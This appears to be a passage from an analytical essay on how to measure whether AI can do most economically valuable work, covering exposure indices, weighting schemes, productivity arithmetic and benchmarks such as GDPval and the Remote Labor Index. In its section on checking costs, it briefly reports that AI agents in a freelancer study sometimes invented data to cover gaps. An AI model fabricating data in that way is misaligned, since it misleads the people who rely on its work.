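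Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) gives a reason to suspect such an error. Across 773 occupations, an index of how much cognitive ability a job requires correlates at 0.85 with the Felten scores and at 0.70 with the scores GPT-4 produced for Eloundou et al. (2023). The two sets of scores correlate at 0.86 with each other, while Webb's patent scores are almost unrelated to either. Rai concludes that the Felten and Eloundou scores are largely measures of thinking work labeled as AI exposure, though he adds that nobody has established what Webb's scores measure.

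Language models mostly affect thinking work, so a good index should have some correlation with how much thinking a job involves. But an index that mainly measures this would be of little use for a threshold, because accountancy takes about as much thought as it did in 2020, while AI has become far better at it. If raters are mainly judging how much thinking jobs involve, that would also explain why they can agree on the order of jobs but disagree about how many AI can do. It's easy to see that accountancy involves more thinking than bricklaying, but harder to know how well AI does accountancy.

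Henseke and colleagues convert every score to a percentile before using it, which makes their analyses less sensitive to differences between raters. But percentiles only rank jobs against each other, so half of all jobs are above the middle whether AI can do all of the work or none of it. Percentiles therefore can't show whether AI has met a threshold that uses the word "most", which depends on how much of the work AI can do.

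The parties to a contract could name a panel of models and use the median score. This would give a definite answer, but they would have to negotiate over which models to include, knowing that the choice might decide the result. Naming only the developer wouldn't be precise enough. Henseke and colleagues found that different versions of Google's Gemini disagreed with one another about as much as models from different companies did.

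### Halving the time and outperforming people

All the indices based on Eloundou and colleagues' rubric have another problem, which better raters wouldn't fix. The rubric counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time a person needs for it, while the Charter requires AI to do the work autonomously and better than people. If AI could exactly halve the time for every task in the economy, exposure would be 100%, but people would still do half the work, and the share of tasks that meet the Charter's standard might be zero.

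The error can also go the other way, because the rubric measures only time savings. Suppose a system judges loan risk better than any analyst, but an analyst who uses it spends as long on each application as before. The task would be E0, even though AI outperforms people at the most important part of it. Old labels cause the same kind of error, since AI may now do alone a task that was E0 in 2023. Exposure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the task share.

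Some evidence suggests that the gap is smaller in practice. When Eloundou and colleagues labelled tasks themselves, they found that a 50% time saving usually meant AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. They also had GPT-4 rate, from 0 to 1, how fully a language model could automate each task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports a correlation of about 0.94 between this automation score and β.

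But a correlation, like a ranking, doesn't show whether the scores are too high overall. If every automation score were half the β score, the correlation would be 1, even though AI could automate only half as much as β implied. A language model also produced the automation scores, and it may have given similar answers because the two questions resembled each other.

A new rubric could have raters answer the Charter's question directly, by judging whether AI working alone would do a task better than the median person paid to do it. Raters might well disagree about this as much as they do about time savings. But the answer is a matter of fact, unlike the choice of δ, and anyone who doubts a rating can check it by giving the same work to AI and to a professional.

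## Weighting the tasks by wages, hours or output

Even if everyone agreed on which tasks AI can do, the task share would depend on how much each task counts. An imaginary economy of 100 full-time workers shows how much the weights can change that share.

| Group | Workers | Pay per worker | Share of work AI can do | Full-time jobs' worth of work AI can do | Wages paid for that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
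| Care and manual workers | 50 | $30,000 | 20% | 10 | $0.30 million |
| Office workers | 30 | $45,000 | 80% | 24 | $1.08 million |
| Professionals | 20 | $120,000 | 60% | 12 | $1.44 million |
| Total | 100 | | | 46 | $2.82 million |

If every hour of work counts equally, the task share is 46%. Weighting tasks by wages raises it to 53.7%, or $2.82 million of the $5.25 million wage bill. If only jobs in which AI can do at least 90% of the work count, the share is zero. A clause that takes effect at "more than half" would be triggered under the wage-weighted measure but not under the other two measures.

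The weights also determine which kind of progress counts most. If AI's share of professional work rose from 60% to 70%, the wage-weighted share would rise by 4.6 percentage points and the hour-weighted share by 2. If its share of care and manual work rose by ten points instead, the wage-weighted share would rise by 2.9 points and the hour-weighted share by 5.

Bouquet and Sheffi found a similar gap in US data when they combined the 2023 exposure ratings with pay and their own estimates of working time. Tasks that a language model could speed up only with extra software (E2) account for 42% of working time but 51% of wages. Unexposed tasks, which are mostly manual, account for 43% of working time and 34% of wages. Tasks that a model can speed up by itself (E1) account for 15% of both. If an E2 task counted three-quarters as much as an E1 task, exposure would be 46.5% by working time and 53.5%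 by wages, almost the same split as in the imaginary economy.

Nobody records pay by task, so Bouquet and Sheffi divided each occupation's wages in proportion to their time estimates. This values a surgeon's paperwork at a surgeon's hourly rate. If AI took over the routine 60% of a lawyer's job, the method would credit it with 60% of the lawyer's salary, even if clients were really paying for the other 40%.

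### What each weight measures

| Weight | Question it answers | Who might favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | How much of people's working time could AI take over? | Trade unions and labour ministries |
| Wages | How much of what employers pay for labour goes to work AI could do? | Investors and tax authorities |
| Whole jobs | How many people have jobs that AI could do almost entirely? | Anyone who wants the commitment to take effect late |
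| Output | How much of the value of goods and services comes from work AI could do? | Finance ministries and parties to a profit-sharing clause |

Wages fit the Charter's phrase "economically valuable" fairly well, because they show what employers will pay for work. Hours fit a promise to workers better, since a care worker who loses a job needs help as much as a lawyer does. But weighting by hours treats an hour of a trainee's time the same as a surgeon's. Counting whole jobs hides partial change, such as the 80% of office work that AI can do in the example.

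Output weights also include the return on machines and buildings. If the equipment that care and manual workers use earns another $1.5 million a year, and the other groups use hardly any, the output of care and manual work is worth $3 million and the output-weighted share is 46.2%. Several tasks usually contribute to one product, so someone has to decide how much of its price to attribute to each task.

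Public services are also hard to weight by output, because state school lessons, for example, have no market price. National statisticians usually value such services at what they cost to provide, which is mostly wages. Output weights are therefore close to wage weights for much of education, health care and policing.

Pay also reflects things other than the value of the work. A licensing law can keep a profession's pay high by limiting who may enter it, and a strong union can raise pay without any change in what its members do. If the care and manual workers in the example won a rise to $45,000, that alone would lower the wage-weighted share from 53.7% to 49.5%, which is below half.

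Weighting by wages gives unpaid work no weight. Suppose people in this economy also do unpaid care equal to 25 full-time jobs, and AI can do 10% of it. Counting those hours lowers the hour-weighted share from 46% to 38.8%, but the wage-weighted share stays the same.

Wage weights also count rich countries more heavily. A bookkeeper who earns $60,000 counts ten times as much as one who earns $6,000 for the same work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño put exposure at 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones. If two countries with those figures had equally large workforces and pay was ten times higher in the rich one, their combined exposure would be 35.6% weighted by employment and about 46% weighted by wages. A promise to all of humanity that used the wage-weighted figure would then depend mainly on what AI could do in the rich country.

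### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known wage-weighted index, which estimates how much of the wage value of American workers' skills AI can technically provide. The paper describes 151 million workers in 923 occupations by their skills and catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools using the same list of skills. The index weights each skill by its importance in an occupation, whether AI tools can perform it, and the occupation's pay and employment.

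The headline figure is 11.7% of wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. The figure for computing and technology occupations, where people already use AI visibly, is 2.2%, or $211 billion. The name refers to this contrast, with technology jobs as the visible tip of the iceberg.

Chopra and colleagues say the index doesn't predict job losses, adoption timelines or net effects on employment. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the danger is but not when an earthquake will happen. The index also excludes robots. They warn that wage weighting leaves out job qualities such as stability and autonomy, and hides differences within an occupation when AI can do only some of its tasks.

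It is hard to tell whether 11.7% is too high or too low even as a measure of ability. Counting a skill everywhere once AI has demonstrated it in one context raises the figure. But the catalogue lowers it by covering only tools that firms could already deploy in 2025, leaving out what the most advanced models could do in tests. Chopra and colleagues sorted states into three groups by their scores and again by their use of Claude, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. That test used only the scores for technology occupations, so it provides little evidence about the other work behind the 11.7%.

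Bouquet and Sheffi also use the US wage bill, but they estimate that about 66% of it goes to tasks with some exposure, counting E2 tasks in full. Weighting by hours instead of wages changed their results by less than ten points. The standard for what AI "can do" matters much more, so parties to a contract should agree on that standard before they negotiate weights.

### From a task share to economic output

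Profit-sharing promises and tax forecasts depend on how much richer AI will make the economy, which can't be calculated from the task share alone. Economists usually connect the two with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when people find a cheaper way to do something, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly that thing's share of total spending multiplied by the percentage saved. If haircuts are 1% of spending and become 20% cheaper to provide, productivity rises by about 0.2%.

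Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this theorem to AI. The calculation, which first circulated in 2024, can be written as:

Gain ≈ exposed share × share worth automating × labour's share of costs × labour cost saving

Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, gives approximate values for the inputs:

- **Exposed share:** tasks that AI could do or speed up account for about 19% of wages.
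- **Share worth automating:** AI is cost-effective for only about a quarter of those tasks.
- **Labour's share of costs:** about 65%.
- **Labour cost saving:** 27%, the average from an experiment in which writers finished 40% faster and one in which call-centre workers resolved 14% more issues per hour.

Multiplying these rounded numbers gives a 0.8% gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu's April 2024 version gave a gain of at most 0.71%, or 0.55% after adjusting for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

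The result depends heavily on the second and fourth inputs. The table keeps the exposed share at 19% and labour's share of costs at 65%.

| Share of exposed work worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 27% | 0.8% |
| A quarter | 80% | 2.5% |
| All | 27% | 3.3% |
| All | 80% | 9.9% |

The same exposed share can therefore correspond to gains that differ by a factor of twelve. Multiplying by the percentage saved is also accurate only for small savings. For larger savings, economists use the logarithm of the speed-up, so work done in a fifth of the time counts as ln 5 = 1.61 instead of 0.8. This doubles the last gain in the table to about 20%.

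The 80% saving comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of working time and its occupation's share of the US wage bill. Anthropic estimated that if everyone adopted current AI over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1 points, about fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate for the latter.

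Adhikari attributes almost the entire gap to the speed-ups and offers three explanations for them. People choose to use Claude for tasks where they expect it to help, Claude is estimating its own usefulness, and AI has improved since the experiments of 2022 and 2023. All three are plausible, but Adhikari's table also shows that Acemoglu counted only a quarter of the exposed work as worth automating, while Anthropic applied no such filter. That difference accounts for a factor of four, separate from any difference in the speed-ups.

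*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) kept Acemoglu's method but used speed-ups from new experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It also assumed that each further year of AI progress cuts the time for a task by 8%, and got about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year.

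In January 2026, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2 by discounting each time saving by Claude's success rate on the task. The 1.8 figure depends on leaving out rare tasks. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times in a million conversations raised it to about 5 points.

Acemoglu's view has also shifted slightly. The current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt them in production. If that is right, the 2024 estimate understated what AI would be able to do, but its cautious assumption about how much of that work firms would hand over may prove more accurate.

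### Bottlenecks and the Baumol effect

All these calculations add up the gains from separate tasks, which can mislead if some tasks are bottlenecks, as *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out. Halving the time a hospital spends on paperwork won't double the number of patients it can treat, unless the staff who did the paperwork can also treat patients.

The economist William Baumol described how work that doesn't get more productive becomes more expensive relative to everything else and, if people still need it, takes up a growing share of spending. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians now earn far more because ensembles have to compete for workers with industries that have become more productive.

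A simple formula shows how this limits growth. It assumes that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and that workers whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones:

G = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

- G is total output compared with before, so 2 means that output has doubled.
- s is the share of spending that originally went to the tasks AI takes over.
- g is how many times cheaper AI makes those tasks.

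In the three-group economy, s is 53.7% if wages are the only cost.

| Cost of AI's tasks | Output (before = 100) | Share of spending on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 46% |
| 10 times cheaper | 194 | 90% |
| 100 times cheaper | 214 | 99% |
| Free | 216 | 100% |

The first tenfold fall in the cost of AI's tasks almost doubles output, but the second adds only another 10%, because by then nearly all spending goes to work that people still do. If spending shares stayed fixed instead, making AI's tasks 100 times cheaper would raise output about twelvefold. Spread over thirty years, the rise from 100 to 214 is about 2.6% a year, which can look ordinary in the statistics. AI could therefore pass a threshold of "most work" without causing an economic boom.

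Real tasks are rarely needed in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, the proportions are fixed, and above one, people shift towards whatever has become cheaper. Anthropic tried different elasticities for the tasks within each occupation, before discounting for failures. Its estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 with an elasticity of 0.5, and rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 with an elasticity of 1.5.

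The history of computing supports the case for bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

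Output would double in that case under the formula above, which assumes that everyone who did cognitive work can move to the remaining tasks. If they can't, perhaps because office workers don't easily become electricians, the gain could be much smaller. So the effect of AI on output depends partly on retraining, which no measure of AI's abilities covers.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. Jones and Tonetti simulated how long that might take. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

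Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that disagreement about bottlenecks is a large part of why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. They disagree mostly about how long people will keep doing the tasks that remain unautomated. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation keeps spreading to new tasks, its effect eventually outweighs the Baumol effect, and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines.

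Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating additional tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated and when, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, it suggests that the share of tasks automated matters a great deal for long-run growth, even if it is a poor guide to growth in any particular decade.

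Checking AI's work may be the last bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of doing measurable work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verifying takes human time. They expect income to move towards people who can confirm that the work is right and take responsibility if it isn't. At the bank, the credit analyst might spend most of the week approving loan recommendations that AI wrote. A measure based on current wages would then give a large weight to approval, which O\*NET might not list as a separate task.

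### Base-year weights or current ones

As in the farming example, the task share can fall even if AI gets no worse. In the three-group economy, competition from AI might push office workers' pay down from $45,000 to $30,000 and professionals' pay from $120,000 to $70,000. The wage bill would then fall to $3.8 million, of which $1.86 million pays for work AI can do. Weighted by current wages, the share would drop from 53.7% to 48.9%, which is below the threshold again.

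The Baumol effect works in the same direction. In the earlier example, when AI's tasks became ten times cheaper, their share of spending fell from 54% to 10%. A developer that would owe money once AI could do most work has reason to prefer current weights, because the success of its own products would make the threshold harder to reach.

Fixing the weights at their base-year values would keep the share at 53.7% even as the economy shifted. But fixed weights also preserve anything unusual about pay in that year, such as high wages caused by a temporary shortage of programmers, and they give no weight to kinds of work invented later. Averaging pay over three years would reduce the first problem. For the second, the parties could also calculate the share with current weights and publish both figures. A wide gap would show that the base year no longer resembled the economy, without changing what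 the parties had promised.

Statistical offices deal with a similar problem in consumer price indices by updating the weights regularly and linking each period to the last. A task share could copy this by valuing each year's improvement in AI at that year's wages and adding it to the previous total. Falling wages alone would then leave the total unchanged, but the total could exceed 100%. If AI could do 54% of the work, made that work ten times cheaper and then learned to do everything else, the remaining tasks would by then make up about 90% of spending, and adding them would bring the total to about 144%. Such a total can't be read as a share of work, so fixed base-year weights are better for a threshold defined as "most" work.

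The data for such weights are easy to get in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and average pay by occupation every year, and Anthropic used the figures for May 2024. The parties could attach a copy of the figures to the contract, but they would have to add data on the self-employed, whom the bureau's survey leaves out.

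## Testing AI systems on paid work

A direct test gives an AI system work that people do for pay and compares its output with a professional's. This is much closer to the Charter's "outperform humans" than an exposure rating is, because it measures what the system produced, while an exposure rating relies on a rater's judgment of what it could produce.

Testers have to choose the tasks, the judges and the standard for a pass, and those choices can affect the score more than the choice of model does. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test of paid work and 6.3% on another.

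### Blind comparison with professionals

The 84.9% comes from GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in autumn 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they took about five occupations with the largest total wages, including only those that GPT-4o classified as at least 60% digital based on their O\*NET tasks. The 44 occupations include compliance officers, film editors and real estate agents.

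People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product a professional made in response. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and AI. A comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work at least as good as the professional's.

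The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties count as successes, so a system that only matched the professional on every task would score 100%.

The graders are the weakest part of GDPval. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, which is about what would happen if each grader picked the wrong product 18% of the time. At that error rate, a system whose work was worse on every task would still score around 18%, and one whose work was better on every task would score around 82%. This estimate is rough, since it ignores ties and graders probably err mostly on close cases, but it suggests that scores in the eighties are near the highest that GDPval can measure.

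The comparisons weren't fully blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts judged GPT-5's work the better of the two in 23% of cases. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest usable but weaker. AI work that loses on GDPval is therefore often still acceptable.

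The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. This is odd, because GDPval was OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, and the company said at launch that the model probably marked the start of AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead gives results for other professional tests, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. A contract that relied on a particular test would have to oblige someone to keep running it.

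### Freelance projects

The 6.3% comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed with Scale Labs. It tests AI on the kinds of projects that clients commission from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, computer-aided design and data analysis. In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape, with a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold. Human judges compare AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated if AI's version is at least as good and a paying client would accept it.

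| System | Projects automated |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last figure is from Anthropic's launch announcement, and the others are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out the RLI gain as evidence that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that AI could not do before.

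Some of the earlier rise came from better tools. For the three models from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5, the testers supplied more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The scores therefore depend on the model, its tools and its budget, and a threshold would have to specify all three.

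The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which they adjusted until it matched the human verdicts on older models. When they used it on newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Like exposure ratings, AI judges seem more reliable for ranking than for measuring absolute levels.

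One bathroom design shows how the AI judge could go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in design software, which current AI is still weak at using. GDPval's automatic grader does better, agreeing with experts 66% of the time, but its developers don't consider it a full substitute for people either.

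### Why one model scored 85% and 6%

GDPval and the RLI have nearly the same rule for success, so most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and the judging. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce well. Many RLI projects require shaping a 3D object or matching an animation to a voice recording.

RLI projects also tend to have several parts, and a failure in one part can spoil the whole project. An architecture project, for example, requires a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images.

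Grader disagreement probably widens the gap too. When two products are close in quality, a GDPval grader may prefer the AI's version almost by chance, which raises a weak system's score. Chance has less effect when a flaw is obvious, such as an animation that is out of sync with its soundtrack.

Longer tasks are not consistently harder for models. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and got steadily worse as tasks got longer, but the RLI paper reports no such decline. Models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, yet finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

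Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, attribute part of the disagreement to each team having made its own tasks. That seems right. Each number describes AI's performance on one team's tasks, and neither team drew its tasks at random from the economy, so neither number is the true level of AI's ability at paid work.

Newer models show similar gaps. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another professional test, while Anthropic's announcement reports a score of about 21% on the RLI. Models can also rank differently on different tests. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on the RLI, but Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 was ahead on GDPval-AA, a variant of OpenAI's test.

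### Thousands of O\*NET tasks

An obvious remedy is to start from a list that covers the whole economy. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT are doing this with more than 10,000 O\*NET tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%, wrote two concrete examples of each and gave them to more than 40 models. People with experience in the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, judging them as a manager would. The main standard is a 7, which means just good enough to use without edits.

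The first results, from more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks, show broad and fairly steady progress. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, success rates would reach 80–95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. Success rates by field ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

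The standard again changes the answer a great deal. For a four-hour task, the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models, including small and old ones, imply these success rates:

| Standard, without edits | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Just good enough to use | 59% |
| At least average quality | 48% |
| Superior quality | 25% |

On the raters' scale, "superior" means better than an average worker would do. Of the three standards, this is the closest to "outperform humans", and AI met it less than half as often as it met the main standard. But the raters never saw a person's version of the same task, so they compared AI's work with what they imagined an average worker would produce.

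This study comes closer to measuring a task share than the other tests do, because its tasks come from a published list with known gaps. It still covers only work that involves text, and each answer is a single response to a written request. It therefore doesn't test the work of an analyst who must find a missing balance sheet in the bank's records before starting the report.

Somerstep and colleagues built an open index of ChatGPT usage by matching about 790,000 work-related conversations from a public collection to O\*NET tasks. They then turned 130 tasks from nine frequently represented occupations into almost 5,000 scenarios in which an AI agent has to use several software tools in the right order. The agent, the Chinese model Kimi-k2.5, usually followed the overall procedure well, with an average score of 4.08 out of 5, but it made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly.

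Almost everything in this test is artificial. Kimi-k2.5 wrote the scenarios, simulated the software tools and took the test, and an AI judge marked it. When writing the scenarios, the model may have overlooked complications that would have made it fail. Anyone can cheaply generate thousands of new scenarios, which helps in tracking change, but a court could not use the 60% pass rate.

### Context, checking and cost

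In all of these tests, someone has defined the task before the AI system starts. GDPval's requests specify where to find the data and how the result should look. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require talking to other people or using confidential personal data or a firm's own software.

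Employers rely on people to supply this context and to stay responsible for their work for months. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is one small, unusual employer, but the result is from late 2026 and covers two of the strongest models available, so there is still a gap between scoring well on tests and doing an employee's job.

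Part of the gap is the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of a simple procedure in which AI tries the task once, an expert reviews the result, and the expert does the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

C = M + R + (1 − w)H

- C is the expected cost of the task.
- M is the cost of running the model.
- R is the cost of the expert's review, $86 on average.
- w is the chance that AI's work is good enough.
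- H is the cost of doing the task by hand, $361 on average.

GPT-5 alone cost less than a dollar per task, 474 times cheaper than a person. With w at 39%, the full procedure cost about $307, a saving of only 15%. If w were 84.9% and the other costs stayed the same, it would cost about $140. Even a perfect system would cost $87, nearly a quarter of the original cost, as long as an expert had to review everything it produced.

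This somewhat overstates the extra supervision, because firms check people's work too. It also leaves out the cost of rare disasters, one of which could wipe out the savings from hundreds of good reports. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. These made up nearly 2% of all the tasks it attempted.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded 48 freelancers and several AI agents doing the same 16 tasks. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to cover gaps. Freelancers who used AI for help within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster. Those who had AI automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and repair its output. Better agents need fewer repairs, so this slowdown has probably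 shrunk since 2025.

Running costs can also decide which systems pass. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. With a difference that large, a clause with a strict cost limit might count Astra and exclude Fable, even though they do similar work.

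A pass rate also doesn't show how reliable a system is. Suppose one system always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another passes each task on 60% of its attempts, so both score 60%. If a threshold counts only tasks that AI completes at least nine times out of ten, the first system's task share is 60% and the second's is zero. An employer could use the first for most of a job but would have to check everything the second did. To tell them apart, testers have to repeat each task many times and publish the results for each task.

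Scores also depend partly on chance. The RLI's published scores all match multiples of 1/240 after rounding, which suggests that it has 240 projects. If those projects are treated as a random sample, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points either way. With a threshold of 45%, nobody could be confident whether the model was above or below it.

### From desk tasks to all work

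A score on desk tasks is hard to relate to "most economically valuable work" without an estimate of how much of the economy those tasks represent. Workers in the 44 GDPval occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Chopra and colleagues put 11.7% of wage value at $1.2 trillion, which implies a total of about $10.3 trillion, so these occupations account for roughly 29% of US wages.

If GPT-5.5's GDPval score holds for all the work in those occupations and AI can do no other work, the task share is 0.849 × 29%, or about 25%. The table shows the same calculation with narrower and wider groups of tasks and with GPT-5.5's RLI score.

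| Work to which the score applies | Share of US work | Task share from GDPval | Task share from RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks in Shao and colleagues' filtered list, all counted equally | 11% | 10% | 0.7% |
| GDPval's 44 occupations, by wages | 29% | 25% | 1.8% |
| All tasks with some exposure to language models, by wages | 66% | 56% | 4% |

Estimates of the share of all work that one model does therefore range from under 1% to 56%. Only the highest exceeds one half, and it assumes that a score from 220 well-specified assignments holds for two-thirds of the wage bill, including the meetings and phone calls that GDPval excludes. The 25% estimate is more defensible but still generous, because an occupation could qualify for GDPval with 40% of its work away from a computer.

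The lowest estimates are too pessimistic for a different reason, because ring designs and animations are a tiny part of desk work. Including Fable 5.2 would also raise the figures in the RLI column more than sixfold. But careful arithmetic can't correct for tasks that nobody tested.

The calculation also assumes that AI can't do physical work, which is becoming less safe to assume. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controlled robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, and that it beat most AI systems built for robotics on a simulated two-arm robot. These tasks are still far easier than a job such as plumbing. None of the four tests includes physical work, so they can't detect when the assumption fails.

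### Limiting the threshold to remote work

One reply is that a threshold could cover only work that people can do remotely on a computer, as METR's and the Forecasting Research Institute's definitions roughly do. Mollick (2026) uses a similar standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requiring AI to match most human experts at the majority of intellectual work done on a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets it.

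Limiting the threshold in this way removes the largest extrapolation in the calculation and suits some promises well. A fund to retrain office workers, for example, should pay out when AI can do office work, even if robots are still bad at laying bricks. The limited threshold would also be reached earlier, which is an advantage for any promise to prepare.

Limiting the standard to remote work changes what the parties have promised. As Mollick says, it leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. If remote work earned a third of all wages, AI could do all of it and still fall well short of "most economically valuable work".

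The parties would also need a fair sample of remote work, which neither GDPval nor the RLI provides. Clients give freelancers work that they can describe in a brief, which is the work that requires the least knowledge of the firm. An employee doing the same job may rely on years of emails and on knowing which manager to ask.

Some testers go further and select only the most lucrative work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general test around shares of GDP or O\*NET, because they expect AI revenue to come mainly from a few fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. Their test deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model scored 12% on it at launch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. This is a good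 argument about where AI companies will earn money, so the test might suit a profit-sharing clause, but not a threshold about most work, which has to include less lucrative sectors in proportion to their size.

A proper sample would not be very expensive. At GDPval's average costs, having professionals complete 400 randomly chosen remote tasks would cost about $144,000, and nine expert comparisons for each task would cost about $310,000. Writing and reviewing the tasks would add to the total, and senior experts charge more than the median wages used in these estimates. But the total would still be small compared with the 20% of revenue that OpenAI was paying Microsoft while their contract depended on AGI. It would be harder to find firms willing to let testers see the confidential files and half-finished conversations that make up much of the real work.

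## Waiting for employment, growth and profit figures

The parties to a promise could also skip the tests and wait for AI's effects to appear in statistics on jobs, pay, growth or profits. For example, a government might promise to fund retraining once employment in a group of office occupations has fallen by a quarter.

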